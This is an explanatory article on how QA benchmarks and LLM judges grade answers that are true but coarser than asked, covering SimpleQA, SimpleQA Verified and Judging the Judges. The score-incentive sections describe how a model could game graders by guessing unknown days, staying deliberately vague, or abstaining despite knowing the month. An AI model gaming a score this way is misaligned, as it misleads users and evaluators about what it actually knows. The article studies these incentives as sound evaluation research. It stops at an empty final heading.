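# Granularity mismatch in factual answers: when a language model gives a coarser date or value than the one asked for

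## When a true answer is too coarse

Granularity is the level of detail at which someone states a fact. A date can be given to the minute, day, month or century, and a place to the street, city or continent. An answer from a person or a language model can be true but still too coarse for whoever asked. The problem is easiest to see with dates, because the calendar already has fixed levels of detail. Researchers who test question-answering systems have dealt with it since at least 2000.

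Suppose someone asks a language model when a public meeting took place. The date on record is 21 July 2023, and the model answers "July 2023". *See and Remember* (2026), a paper on an agent that navigates websites, uses the same two dates to illustrate an error it labels "Granularity Mismatch". The answer is underspecified, meaning that it is consistent with the truth but coarser than the required precision. The required precision is the coarsest level of detail that still answers the question for the purpose at hand.

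Three other kinds of reply differ from a too-coarse answer. "19 July 2023" is false, although it has exactly the level of detail the asker wanted. "21 July 2023 at 14:30" is over-precise if the record contains no clock time, because it gives more detail than the evidence supports, even if the meeting happened to begin at 14:30. "I don't know" is an abstention.

Whether an answer is over-precise depends on the evidence behind it, so readers can't tell from the wording alone. If a model's only source is a newsletter dated "July 2023" and it answers "21 July 2023", it has guessed the day. If the guess is correct, anyone who compares the answer with the record will still mark it right.

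A full date implies the month and year, but "July 2023" doesn't imply the day. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, build this asymmetry into their measure of accuracy. They count a year as correct when the stored answer is a full date in that year, and they count any answer finer than the stored one as incorrect because they cannot verify the additional detail. A false date can also imply a true month. If a model answers "19 July 2023" for an event that happened on another day that month, its answer is false, but "July 2023" would have been true.

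Information theory uses bits to measure how much a coarser answer leaves out. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. "July 2023" leaves 31 possible days, and finding the right one takes log₂ 31, or about 4.95 bits. "2023" leaves 365 days and a gap of about 8.5 bits, so adding "July" supplies roughly 3.6 bits. These figures treat every day as equally likely. An asker who already knows that the meeting fell on a Friday has only four days of July 2023 to choose from and needs two more bits. Some researchers use such counts to score informativeness, meaning how much a correct answer narrows down the possibilities.

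### Containing intervals and rounding

A model can make a time coarser by giving an interval that contains it or by rounding it to a nearby value, and only the interval is sure to stay true. If a meeting began at 14:58, "in the afternoon" is true however strict the listener is. The meeting did not begin at "15:00", so that answer holds only for a listener who allows a couple of minutes either way. Quantities work the same way. If 1,247 people came, "more than a thousand" is true, and "1,200" is off by 47.

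Truncating a value and rounding it can give different results. Truncating 14:58 to the hour gives 14, while rounding it to the nearest hour gives 15.

The computer scientist Jerry Hobbs formalized the idea of granularity in a 1985 conference paper, *Granularity*. He argued that people look at the world at various grain sizes and keep only the distinctions that serve their present interests. He counted two things as indistinguishable when nothing relevant to the task tells them apart. Hobbs (2002) applied this idea to clocks and calendars in *Temporal Granularity*, a note he posted to a mailing list on machine-readable descriptions of time. The note contains both kinds of coarsening.

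In the calendar kind, two moments are indistinguishable if they fall in, for example, the same calendar year. Years do not overlap, so the relation is transitive. If A shares a year with B and B with C, then A shares a year with C. In the other kind, two moments are indistinguishable if they are less than some fixed distance apart. Hobbs uses one minute. Then 9:34:10 is indistinguishable from 9:34:50, and 9:34:50 from 9:35:30, but 9:34:10 is distinguishable from 9:35:30 because they are eighty seconds apart. A reasoning program can safely treat moments in the same year as equal when only years matter. Hobbs warns that it may derive contradictions if it treats nearby moments as equal, and whether the gain in speed justifies that risk depends on the task.

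The failure of transitivity matters in practice because facts often pass through several sources, each of which may round them. Rounding 1,247 to the nearest ten gives 1,250, and rounding that to the nearest hundred, with halves going up, gives 1,300. Rounding 1,247 directly to the nearest hundred gives 1,200. Going from day to month to year causes no such drift, because each month lies within one year. Weeks are an exception, since they can straddle months and years. Dates near the end of a month raise a different problem. If the correct date is 31 July, a test that checks only the month will accept 1 July, which is thirty days off, but reject 1 August, which is one day off.

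People often round their answers, and others rarely object. In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber give the example of a woman whose watch reads 3:08 and who is likely to say "3:10" when a stranger asks the time. They argue that people tend to give the answer that lets the hearer draw the conclusions that matter with the least effort, even if it isn't strictly true, and they report three experiments in support. Philosophers of language disagree about whether such an answer is false. On one view, "3 pm" refers to a short stretch of time around three o'clock, so a rounded answer would be an interval that contains the true value but whose limits are unstated. Anyone scoring answers needs to know those limits. In *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, Breck, Burger and colleagues say that a response of 1.39 billion should pass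 when the stored answer is 1.4 billion, and they suggest storing a range such as 1.35 to 1.45 billion.

### What the asker needs

Any range that contains the correct value is a true answer, so truth alone does not make an answer adequate. Breck and colleagues (2000) illustrate this with George Washington. "Virginia", "the United States" and "Earth" are all correct answers to a question about his birthplace, but only "Virginia" is of much use. For the date of his death, a system could answer 1799, the 18th century or the second millennium. They consider 1799 desirable and the century possibly so. They add that a question about when Washington lived, rather than when he died, might call for a different level of detail.

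The answer "Earth" breaks a norm that the philosopher Paul Grice described in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). Grice treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which each side expects the other to follow certain maxims. The first maxim of Quantity tells speakers to be as informative as the current purposes of the exchange require, and an underspecified answer breaks it. An over-precise answer breaks the maxims of Quality, which forbid saying what one believes is false or lacks adequate evidence for.

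Sometimes a speaker cannot give as much detail as the listener needs without going beyond the evidence. In Grice's example, A and B are planning A's holiday in France, and both know that A would like to visit a friend, C, if the detour is not too long. A asks where C lives, and B replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." B knows that this is less informative than A needs. Since nothing suggests that B is being uncooperative, A can explain the reply only by supposing that B lacks the evidence to say more. B has therefore implied that B does not know which town C lives in.

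Someone who reads "July 2023" can make the same inference. If the model could not determine the day, the inference is correct and the coarse answer is the best the model could honestly give. If the model had the full date and left out the day, the reader will probably conclude that the day is unknown and may stop looking. Grice counts a quiet violation of a maxim as liable to mislead, and here the answer would mislead even though it is true. Because the text is identical in both cases, a grader who sees only the answer cannot tell whether the model was being careful or careless.

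How precise an answer should be depends on its purpose as much as on the evidence. Hobbs's note describes someone planning a robbery, who may not care when anything happens until the last week. During that week only the day matters, then on the day itself the hour matters, and during the robbery events may need to be timed to within ten seconds. Similarly, "July 2023" is a complete answer for someone who wants to know whether a meeting came before a deadline in August, since any day in July would lead to the same conclusion, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the meeting came before a vote on 20 July.

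Most people who ask a factual question do not say what they need the answer for. Grice compares information to money, because the giver often does not know what the recipient will use it for. When a more specific statement would let the hearer answer a considerable variety of further questions, he thinks there is a presumption that the speaker should include the detail. A full date lets the asker find the weekday, count the days to another event or put the two events in order, which is a good reason for a model that has the day to give it by default. Giving too much detail seems a milder fault. Grice lists a second maxim of Quantity, against giving more information than the exchange requires, but he calls it disputable and allows that the excess may only waste time.

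### Comparing an answer with the stored one

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, each paired with a reference answer, also called the gold answer. It seldom specifies who is asking and why. A grader, which may be a rule, a person or another model, compares the model's reply with the reference answer.

The simplest rule is exact match, which accepts a reply only if its text equals a reference answer after light clean-up, such as removing capitals and punctuation. A softer rule, the F1 score, gives partial credit for shared words. It combines the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the reply. Qaviar, the automatic grader that Breck and colleagues built, uses only the second share, which they call recall, and accepts a reply whose recall exceeds a threshold. The table shows exact match, F1 and recall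 for a reference answer of "21 July 2023", counting each part of the date as a word.

| Reply | Kind of answer | Exact match | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 21, 2023 | correct, different order | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| July 2023 | underspecified | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 2023 | underspecified | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 19 July 2023 | false | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 21 July 2023 at 14:30 | over-precise | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
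| I don't know | abstention | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Exact match gives every row zero, including the first, which is the right date in American order. The F1 score puts the false date above the true year. Recall cannot separate "July 2023" from "19 July 2023", and Qaviar would accept both at one threshold that Breck and colleagues discuss, anything above 0.25. None of these rules accounts for a day being part of a month. Numbers and dates were Qaviar's weak point. Breck and colleagues checked 990 responses and judged Qaviar clearly wrong on 38, 19 of which involved numeric expressions.

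Human graders understand dates, but they do not always agree on what answer a question requires. Qaviar's test data came from the first large-scale evaluation of general question-answering systems. Voorhees and Tice report in *Building a Question Answering Test Collection* that the assessors in that evaluation legitimately disagreed about whether a response answered the question.

In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) judged 1,490 answers from 12 systems by hand and found 493 that they considered correct although exact match had rejected them. Differences in granularity, in time or place, accounted for 15.0% of these. For example, they accept both "1960" and "July 4, 1960" as the date when the 50th star joined the United States flag. The 15.0% includes answers finer than the reference answer as well as coarser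 ones. The annotators also judged each answer without seeing the reference answer, which probably made a bare year look more complete than it would have next to a full date. The category is also loosely defined, since Kamalloo and colleagues put "1524" and "the 16th century" under a different heading, with approximate numbers such as 3.97 and 3.99 degrees, even though a year and a century also differ in granularity.

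The same study tried an LLM judge, a language model that grades answers according to written instructions. The judge received the question, the reference answer and the candidate answer, and had to say only whether the candidate was correct. The instructions did not define "correct", and the judge accepted most of the granularity cases that exact match had rejected.

Other researchers write the rule down. *Judging the Judges* (2024) instructs the judge to mark "December" incorrect when the answer is "December 20", but to accept "December 20, in Paris" if the extra information is not wrong. A judge following these instructions will mark "July 2023" incorrect, while the annotators who accepted "1960" for the flag would presumably have accepted it. The judge and the annotators differ only in how much detail they require in answer to a "when" question. The benchmarks, memory systems and training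 methods in the following sections each apply their own rule to "July 2023".

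## SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified: precision set by the question and the reference answer

Benchmark writers can set how precise an answer must be by specifying the level of detail in the question. OpenAI did this with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (30 October 2024), the company hired people to browse the web and write questions with answers. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer, and only questions on which the two agreed went into the set.

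Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required each question to have a single, indisputable answer, so question writers had to specify the kind of answer expected. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" was too vague, because Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin both fit. The writer had to ask which city or which company. Similarly, writers had to ask "what year" or "what date" instead of just "when".

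One of the published examples asks for the "day, month, and year" the RIAA certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* as Gold. The stored answer is October 23, 2018. "October 2018" could fairly count as an answer if the question were only "When?", but here it omits the day that was requested. The grading therefore doesn't depend on the asker's purpose, which would normally decide how much detail is enough but is unknown here.

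Much of SimpleQA relies on the question and reference answer to set the required precision. Wei and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the answers by type and found that 32.8% were dates, 15.3% numbers and 9.9% places, all of which can be stated more or less precisely.

People still give coarse answers to explicitly worded questions. As a final check, a third person answered 1,000 of the questions, and the automatic grader rejected 56 of the answers. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 by hand and attributed 15 to grader mistakes, 28 to faults in the benchmark, and 13 to the third person's own errors. Seven of those 13 were incomplete answers, such as a year alone where the question asked for month and year.

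### The three grades

The grader is a ChatGPT model that receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply, along with a long page of instructions and examples. It returns one of three letters, which stand for correct, incorrect and not attempted. A reply is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and contradicts no part of it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even with a hedge such as "I think". It is not attempted if it does not fully give the reference answer but does not contradict it either. This last grade includes replies such as "I don't know" and incomplete answers that don't contradict the reference.

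The instructions also say that when the reference answer contains more than the question asked for, a reply needs to give only what was asked. One example is a question about the episode of *Grey's Anatomy* in which two characters legally marry. The reference answer gives the season, episode number and title, but a reply passes with either the season and episode numbers or the title. The grader should also ignore omitted details that anyone would infer from the question. If the question asks for a city and the reference answer is "San Francisco, California", "San Francisco" passes.

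A reply therefore needs as much detail as the question asks for, and that detail must match the reference answer. The table applies the definitions literally to a meeting whose date in the reference answer is 21 July 2023.

| Reply | "What day, month, and year?" | "What month and year?" | "What year?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | correct | correct | correct |
| July 2023 | not attempted | correct | correct |
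| 2023 | not attempted | not attempted | correct |
| 19 July 2023 | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| 21 July 2023 at 14:30 | correct | correct | correct |

The grade in the fourth row is harsh, since the model only had to name the year, but a wrong day does contradict the reference answer. The grade in the last row is lenient, because the reply contains the full date and contradicts none of it, but the clock time might be invented and the grader can't check it. Ellinger and Groh's measure would reject the reply for the added detail.

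### Numbers and the last significant figure

A question can ask for a day or a year, but few people would ask for a number "to the nearest ten thousand". For numbers, Wei and colleagues let the reference answer set the precision, so a reply has to be "correct to the last significant figure in the gold answer". Their example is the number of citations of the paper that introduced the Transformer, with a reference answer of 120k.

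The last significant figure of 120k is the 2, in the ten-thousands place. A reply passes if it rounds to 120,000 at the nearest ten thousand, so anything from 115,000 up to just under 125,000 is accepted. The instructions therefore list 120k, 124k and 115k as correct, and 113k and 100k as incorrect. If the final zero in "120" also counted as significant, only replies between 119,500 and 120,500 would pass, and 115k and 124k would fail. The examples show that the zero doesn't count in 120k, but a grader given a reference answer of 350 km has to decide again whether the zero counts.

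Two more replies, "around 100k" and "more than 50k", count as not attempted because they neither confirm nor contradict the reference answer, 120k. "More than 50k" gives an interval that contains the answer but is far too wide. "Around 100k" is a rounded value, and 120k rounded to one significant figure is 100k. A model with the same rough knowledge could reply just "100k", but the grader should read that as a claim at the precision of the reference answer and mark it wrong. "I think it's 100k" is also marked wrong, since hedged errors are still errors. The grader has to treat "around" as part of the claim and "I think" as a remark about the speaker's confidence.

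The rule's main weakness is that its tolerance depends on how someone wrote the reference answer. A stored answer of 120k allows an error of about 4% on either side, while a stored 8,282 allows no other whole number, even though the person asking may not need the extra precision. One example in the instructions also breaks the rule. It accepts "1.75" for a question about a person's height in metres when the stored answer is 1.73 m. The example is meant to show that a reply may omit the unit, so the mismatched digits are apparently an oversight. Researchers still copy the rule into new graders, including the one in *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026).

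### "July 2023" under the full instructions

Under a literal reading of the definitions, "July 2023" counts as not attempted when the question asks for the day. The number examples support this reading, since "more than 50k" is consistent with 120k but less precise, much as "July 2023" is with 21 July 2023.

In a contrasting example, the question is what Barack Obama's children are called, and the reference answer is Malia and Sasha. Wei and colleagues list the reply "Malia." as incorrect. They list another reply, which names Malia and adds that the speaker is unsure about the other child, as not attempted. Both replies omit Sasha, and neither contains a false name.

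The two can be reconciled. When someone asks for the names of all the children, answering with a single name falsely implies that there is only one child. "July 2023" doesn't mislead in this way, because nobody would conclude that the meeting took place on no particular day. On this reading, a bare month is still graded as not attempted. But the instructions don't explain the distinction, and a language model that grades by resemblance to the examples could easily treat the month as an incomplete reply and mark it incorrect. The answer "July 2023, but I don't know the day" is less likely to be marked incorrect, because it matches the example with the unsure speaker.

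The third person's incomplete answers may not support the harsher reading. Wei and colleagues report them among the answers the grader classified as incorrect, but they give only two outcomes for that check, 94.4% correct and 5.6% incorrect, so "incorrect" may mean "anything other than correct".

Wei and colleagues read 100 replies of each grade and disagreed with the grader on two of the 300, but they do not report how many were partial dates, so their check doesn't show how reliably the grader handles them. Anyone who runs the benchmark also chooses a grader model. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for a widely available version of both tests, gives GPT-4o as the default grader for SimpleQA, with a setting that leaves some randomness in its output, so a borderline reply could get different grades on different runs. Some later researchers have removed the doubt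 about partial answers by rewriting the definitions. *Cortex* (2026), for example, counts an "incomplete" answer as incorrect and only one too vague to make a factual claim as not attempted.

The scheme also relies on the grader to accept the reference answer as given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by asking thirteen LLM judges to grade against reference answers that had been replaced with wrong ones. With randomly chosen replacements on a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell from 97.6% to 95.3%. The judges tended to fall back on what they had already learned. Lee and colleagues swapped one name or term for another and did not vary the level of detail, so their result is only indirect evidence about coarse dates. The tendency matters most where sources conflict. Wei and colleagues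 mention that two reputable websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the Naval Reserve, and a judge that has learned one date may reject a reply that matches the other.

### What the label does to the score

Wei and colleagues summarize the grades in two percentages. "Overall correct" is the share of all questions that the model got right, and "correct given attempted" is the share it got right among those it attempted. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays close to the lower value. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted,

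F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n).

An incorrect answer adds two to the denominator and a question not attempted adds one, so an error costs more than silence.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions that each ask for a full date. It gets 60 right and 25 wrong, and for the other 15 it gives the right month without the day.

| Grade for the 15 coarse answers | Overall correct | Correct given attempted | F-score |
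|---|---|---|---|
| not attempted | 60% | 70.6% | 0.65 |
| incorrect | 60% | 60% | 0.60 |
| correct | 75% | 75% | 0.75 |

Every row has the same model and the same answers, so the 15-point gap between the lowest and highest scores comes entirely from the grading.

If coarse answers count as incorrect, a model optimized for a high score should never give only the month. That answer is penalized as much as a false date, while a guess at the day might be right. "I don't know" also scores better than the month, so a model tuned to this score may give that answer even when it could have given the correct month.

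If coarse answers count as not attempted, an honest answer that gives only the month scores the same as "I don't know", and guessing the day may still score higher. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing always improves the expected F-score when the model's confidence is above 50%, but the actual break-even point is lower. In the first row, F is 120/185. Replacing one of the 15 coarse answers with a guess that has probability p of being right changes the expected F-score to (120 + 2p)/186, which is an improvement once p exceeds about 0.32. This threshold is half the F-score, and that relationship holds very nearly at any score. At the first row's score, a model that can narrow the date only to a month has a 1 in 31 chance of guessing the day and should give just the month. If it can also establish that the meeting fell on a Friday, its chance is 1 in 4, which is still too low. With three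 candidate days left, it should guess. For a weak model with an F-score of 0.10, any chance above about 5% is enough.

If coarse answers count as correct, a model can raise its score by being vague, even where it could say more. Suppose it answers 100 date questions and gets 25 wrong, but ten of the wrong dates have the right month and year. Leaving out the day in those ten answers would raise its score from 0.75 to 0.85, and giving only the year might raise it further.

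None of these labels ranks an answer that stops at the month above no answer and below the full date, as most people would. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) uses a similar grader with a fourth grade for accurate answers that are "not at the correct level of detail".

Wei and colleagues also suggest a score that removes the F-score's incentive to guess at 50% confidence. A correct answer earns one point, a question not attempted earns nothing, and an incorrect answer loses a fixed number of points chosen by whoever runs the test. With a penalty of nine points, guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. With a penalty of one point, the model in the example averages 0.35 if its coarse answers are labelled not attempted, 0.20 if incorrect and 0.50 if correct, so the choice of label matters even more than under the F-score. Artificial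 Analysis, a company that compares models, uses a newer index, based on different questions, that likewise penalizes wrong answers relative to abstentions.

### A range for each number

In September 2025, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google published *SimpleQA Verified*, a revised version of the benchmark. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000, removing near-duplicates, ambiguous questions and questions with wrong answers. One cluster they thinned out had 119 questions about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities.

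Haas and colleagues also checked whether each date was as specific as its question required. Some questions asked for a month and year, or for a full date, while the stored answer was too specific or not specific enough. An answer that is too specific does little harm, since a reply needs only what the question asks for. An answer that is not specific enough is a more serious problem, because if the question asks for a day and the stored answer is only "July 2023", a grader can't tell whether 19 July or 21 July is correct. They went back to the sources and corrected these cases.

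For numbers, SimpleQA Verified replaces the significant-figure rule with an acceptable range written into each reference answer, and tells the grader to accept anything inside it. The range is set question by question, with the following categories as a guide.

| Category | What belongs in it | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| No range | identifiers, codes and data errors | 16 (8%) |
| Exact match | counts of up to 50 items, and quantities that are exact by nature | 89 (44%) |
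| About ±1% | mostly values from 51 to 10,000, such as lengths, areas and votes | 84 (42%) |
| About ±5% | mostly values above 10,000, such as large populations and national budgets | 12 (6%) |

Their examples show how the grades changed. One question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, and the stored answer is 8,282. A model's reply of 8,333 was graded incorrect under the old instructions but is now correct because the accepted range is 8,199 to 8,365. Another question asks for the length of a 1989 cycle race in Cape Town, stored as 105 km. A reply of 103 km changed from incorrect to correct because the range is now 103 to 107 km. An Indian chief justice served for 1 year and 161 days, and a reply of 1 year and 162 days is now also correct.

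In the Edinburgh Castle example, the question asks for the "exact number" of visitors in 2018, which was 2,111,578. A model answered 2,111,532, which was 46 off. Accepting that answer seems reasonable, but the new range runs from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, so "2.1 million" would pass too. The grader follows the range in the reference answer, even though the question asks for an exact number.

Some ranges in the revised instructions are narrower than before. The 120k example now has a range of 118k to 122k, which excludes 115k and 124k, two replies that the old instructions listed as correct. The height example now runs from 1.72 m to 1.74 m, so "1.75" now fails. Neither range follows the categories closely. A value of 120,000 would normally get 5%, or 114k to 126k. The categories also make the tolerance jump at 10,000, from about 100 to about 500. These are judgement calls about how much error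 an asker would tolerate, but anyone who disagrees with a range can see it in the reference answer and change it.

When Haas and colleagues rewrote the numeric reference answers as ranges, the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one model they measured, rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the 1,073 questions then in the set. Gemini attempted nearly every question, so roughly twenty answers changed from wrong to right with no change in the model.

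Dates have no such range, so a calendar date that is one day off is still incorrect, even though a length of service that is one day off can pass. The difference is somewhat reasonable because, unlike a date, a length of service depends on whether one counts both the first and the last day.

### Hedged answers and extra detail

To find other weak spots in the grader, Haas and colleagues had the original grader mark replies from several models ten times each, with its randomness increased, and then read the replies whose marks varied most. One such reply was to a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. The stored answer is 7. The model replied that the series gave no precise figure but that he had been there for a very long time. This is an underspecified answer with an explanation, and the grader's marks were inconsistent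 on whether it counted as an attempt.

The revised instructions contain more examples of this kind of evasion, all listed as not attempted. They also add a rule for replies that mention several candidates. If the reply settles on one, the grader judges that one; otherwise, the reply is graded as not attempted. The original instructions listed a reply that gave three possible pairs of names for the Obama children as incorrect, while the revised ones list a very similar reply as not attempted. The same change would apply to "either 20 or 21 July 2023". Haas and colleagues wanted models to gain nothing by listing guesses in the hope that one is right, and a grade of not attempted achieves that without marking the reply incorrect.

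Under a second new rule, the grader should judge only the part of the reply that directly answers the question and ignore the rest unless it contradicts the reference answer. The grader therefore doesn't penalize harmless background, but it still doesn't penalize an invented clock time after a correct date either. The one-word reply "Malia." remains on the list of incorrect answers, so the grade for a bare "July 2023" is as uncertain as before.

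### Scores

When Wei and colleagues first ran SimpleQA in 2024, the best model they tested, OpenAI's o1-preview, answered 42.7% of the questions correctly. In September 2025, Haas and colleagues reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score on SimpleQA Verified, 55.6%, ahead of GPT-5 at 52.3%. Google DeepMind reported in December 2025 that accuracy had risen from 54.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1% with Gemini 3 Pro. In 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, listed a best score of 94% and a score of 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, released that February. All these figures are for models without web search. Haas and colleagues found that scores were close to perfect with search.

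In the September 2025 results, Claude Opus 4 left 64.5% of the questions unattempted, against 5.4% for GPT-5. It was right on 54.1% of the questions it attempted, about the same as GPT-5 at 53.8%, but its F-score was only 28.3%. The published table puts all unattempted questions in one column headed "Hedged", so a reader cannot tell how many were refusals and how many were true answers that lacked a day or a digit.

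Epoch AI's methods page, *SimpleQA Verified*, gives the share of questions answered correctly, so its figures are not directly comparable with the F-scores. By that measure, the model with 15 coarse dates scores 60% whether they count as incorrect or as not attempted. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has added an instruction to every question because models differed widely in how often they declined to answer. The instruction describes the test as a guessing game with no penalty for errors and asks for a single best guess. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. With it, the average share of questions declined across the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%.

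The instruction makes it easier to compare what different models can recall. It also encourages a model that can recall only the month to guess a day, because any day in July has a 1 in 31 chance of earning a point, while "July 2023" earns none.

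## Graders told to mark underspecified answers wrong

Some graders mark "July 2023" wrong when the reference answer is 21 July 2023. One such grader scores V-GEMS, the website-navigating agent from *See and Remember*, on a test set of 680 questions that a program generated from live websites about education, conferences, organizations and games.

A language model compares each of the agent's answers with the reference answer and gives it 1 or 0. Its instructions are to compare strictly, look for the key facts from the reference answer and forgive only minor differences in wording. An answer gets 0 if it is wrong, lacks key parts or fails to answer the question. The instructions don't mention granularity, but if the reference answer includes the day, "July 2023" would probably get 0 for leaving it out, the same score as an invented date or a refusal.

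Another prompt gives a model the question, the reference answer, the agent's answer and the text of the web pages, and asks it to assign the error to one of four categories. The table applies these categories to an imaginary question about when and where a public meeting took place. The reference answer is "21 July 2023, in the town hall", and the website also gives 14 July as the deadline for written comments.

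| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | states specific facts that appear nowhere in the web pages | 3 August 2023, in the library |
| Totally Incorrect | picks the wrong fact from the web pages | 14 July 2023, in the town hall |
| Missing Key Info | correct, but omits an item or a part of the question | 21 July 2023 |
| Imprecise (Granularity Mismatch) | correct in direction, but lacks the required detail | July 2023, in the town hall |

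The prompt describes an imprecise answer as "vague rather than wrong". Such answers are hard to distinguish from Missing Key Info, because a date without the day is also missing a part. The prompt's example, "July 2023" for 21 July 2023, settles that case but not similar ones, such as a street address without the house number.

The classifier receives the web pages, so when an agent gives only the month, it could also check whether the agent carelessly dropped the day from a full date or reported everything it had found. The prompt doesn't include this check, so the answer counts as imprecise either way.

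*See and Remember* shows how common each error is only in a chart, with no percentages in the text. The text counts five kinds of failure, evidently the four above plus refusal. It reports fewer refusals once the agent could backtrack to earlier pages and fewer hallucinations with other additions, but missing information remained a problem. V-GEMS averaged 0.65, against 0.49 for the earlier agent it builds on, so about a third of its answers failed. The text doesn't discuss imprecise answers, so it is unclear how many of those failures were true but vague.

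### How often judges catch an underspecified answer

A strict rule has an effect only if the grader notices that an answer is vague. *Judging the Judges*, first posted in 2024, measured this directly. Nine models, ranging from small Llama 2 models to GPT-4 Turbo, answered 400 questions drawn at random from TriviaQA, a collection from trivia and quiz-league websites. Eleven language models and two string-matching rules graded the answers. One rule required an exact match, and the other accepted any reply that contained a reference answer.

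Human annotators supplied the correct marks. Under their guidelines, "December" is incorrect when the answer is "December 20". Three people marked 1,200 answers, and on average each agreed with the majority on 98.5% of them. After that, the researchers relied on one person per answer.

Raw agreement can make a lenient judge look good, so the researchers also used Scott's π, which corrects for agreement by chance:

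π = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judge and the human agree. The chance level, p_e, is the share on which they would agree if both assigned marks at random in their combined proportions. Suppose the human marks 80% of answers correct and the judge marks everything correct. They agree on 80% of answers, so p_o is 0.80. Their combined share of "correct" marks is 90%, so p_e is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and π is −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

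The human annotators reached a π of 0.96. The best judges were Llama-3 70B and Llama-3.1 70B at 0.88 and GPT-4 Turbo at 0.87. The "contains" rule scored 0.64 and exact match 0.47. Llama-3 8B agreed with the humans on more than 80% of answers, but its π was only 0.59.

The researchers sorted the wrong answers among 900 outputs of a small Llama model by type to see which mistakes the best judges missed. The table gives the share of each type that two judges marked incorrect.

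| Type of wrong answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama-3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong person or thing | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Too many items | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| Too few items | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Underspecified | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Other | 20.0% | 40.0% |

Both judges caught almost every wrong name, but GPT-4 Turbo marked about two thirds of the underspecified answers as correct, and Llama-3 70B marked more than three quarters as correct. The paper's example of an underspecified answer is a list of Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward", "Mary" and "Elizabeth" without their numbers. The researchers don't report how many cases were dates.

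How common such answers were is also unclear. The published shares of the five types add up to 131%, with underspecified answers at 37.3%. Overlap between the types can't explain the excess, because at least 24 of those 37.3 points would then also have to be wrong names, and the judges would have caught nearly all of them. The figure is probably a misprint, since a share of about 7% would bring the total to about 100%. In that case, underspecified answers were under 3% of everything the small Llama model produced, and a judge that marked two thirds of them correct would raise the model's score by less than two points. This would explain how a judge can agree closely with humans overall and still miss most underspecified answers. The problem could be larger on SimpleQA, where a third of the answers are dates.

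The judges may not have been given the rule. The researchers built the judges' prompts from the human guidelines, but the prompt printed for the main experiment omits the "December" example and only asks whether the response is correct, given the references. If the error analysis used the same prompt, its detection rates measure what judges do by default rather than how well they follow a strict instruction.

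A separate experiment varied the instructions. Two short prompts, of about 45 and 58 tokens (word pieces), only asked for a verdict. A prompt of 245 tokens added guidelines, including that an answer must contain all the information in the reference. The longest, at 301 tokens, included the "December" rule. GPT-4 Turbo and the two 70B Llama-3 models agreed with humans about equally well under all four prompts, and slightly more under the longer ones. The other judges agreed with humans less as the instructions got longer, perhaps because they couldn't follow so many at once. The reported results cover only overall agreement, so they don't show whether the "December" rule helped any judge reject answers that gave only a month.

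### Measuring leniency

*Judging the Judges* also estimates whether judges err toward leniency or strictness. In its model, a judge applies the right criteria with probability P_c and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability P₊, whatever the answer is. A wrong answer therefore passes with probability (1 − P_c)P₊, and a right answer fails with probability (1 − P_c)(1 − P₊). A P₊ above 0.5 means that the judge is lenient.

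| Judge | P_c | P₊ | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 9% | 4% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 12% | 1% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 34% | under 1% |
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 6% | 26% |

Ten of the eleven language models had a P₊ above 0.5. The exception was JudgeLM, a small model trained specifically to grade.

A judge can be lenient towards vague answers and still give lower total scores than human graders. The humans marked about 70% of the answers correct, so in every 100 answers GPT-4 Turbo would pass about three of the 30 wrong ones and fail about three of the 70 right ones. These errors nearly cancel, and GPT-4 Turbo's total scores were slightly below the human ones for seven of the nine models. Anyone who compared only the totals would think it a little strict and miss its tolerance for vague answers. By contrast,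 Llama-3 70B scored all nine models higher than the humans did, in one case 64% against 56.5%.

Leniency matters less for ranking models than for scoring them. Even the crude "contains" rule put the nine models in almost the same order as human graders did, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But a lenient judge will favour a model that often leaves out the day over one that doesn't.

### Newer judges

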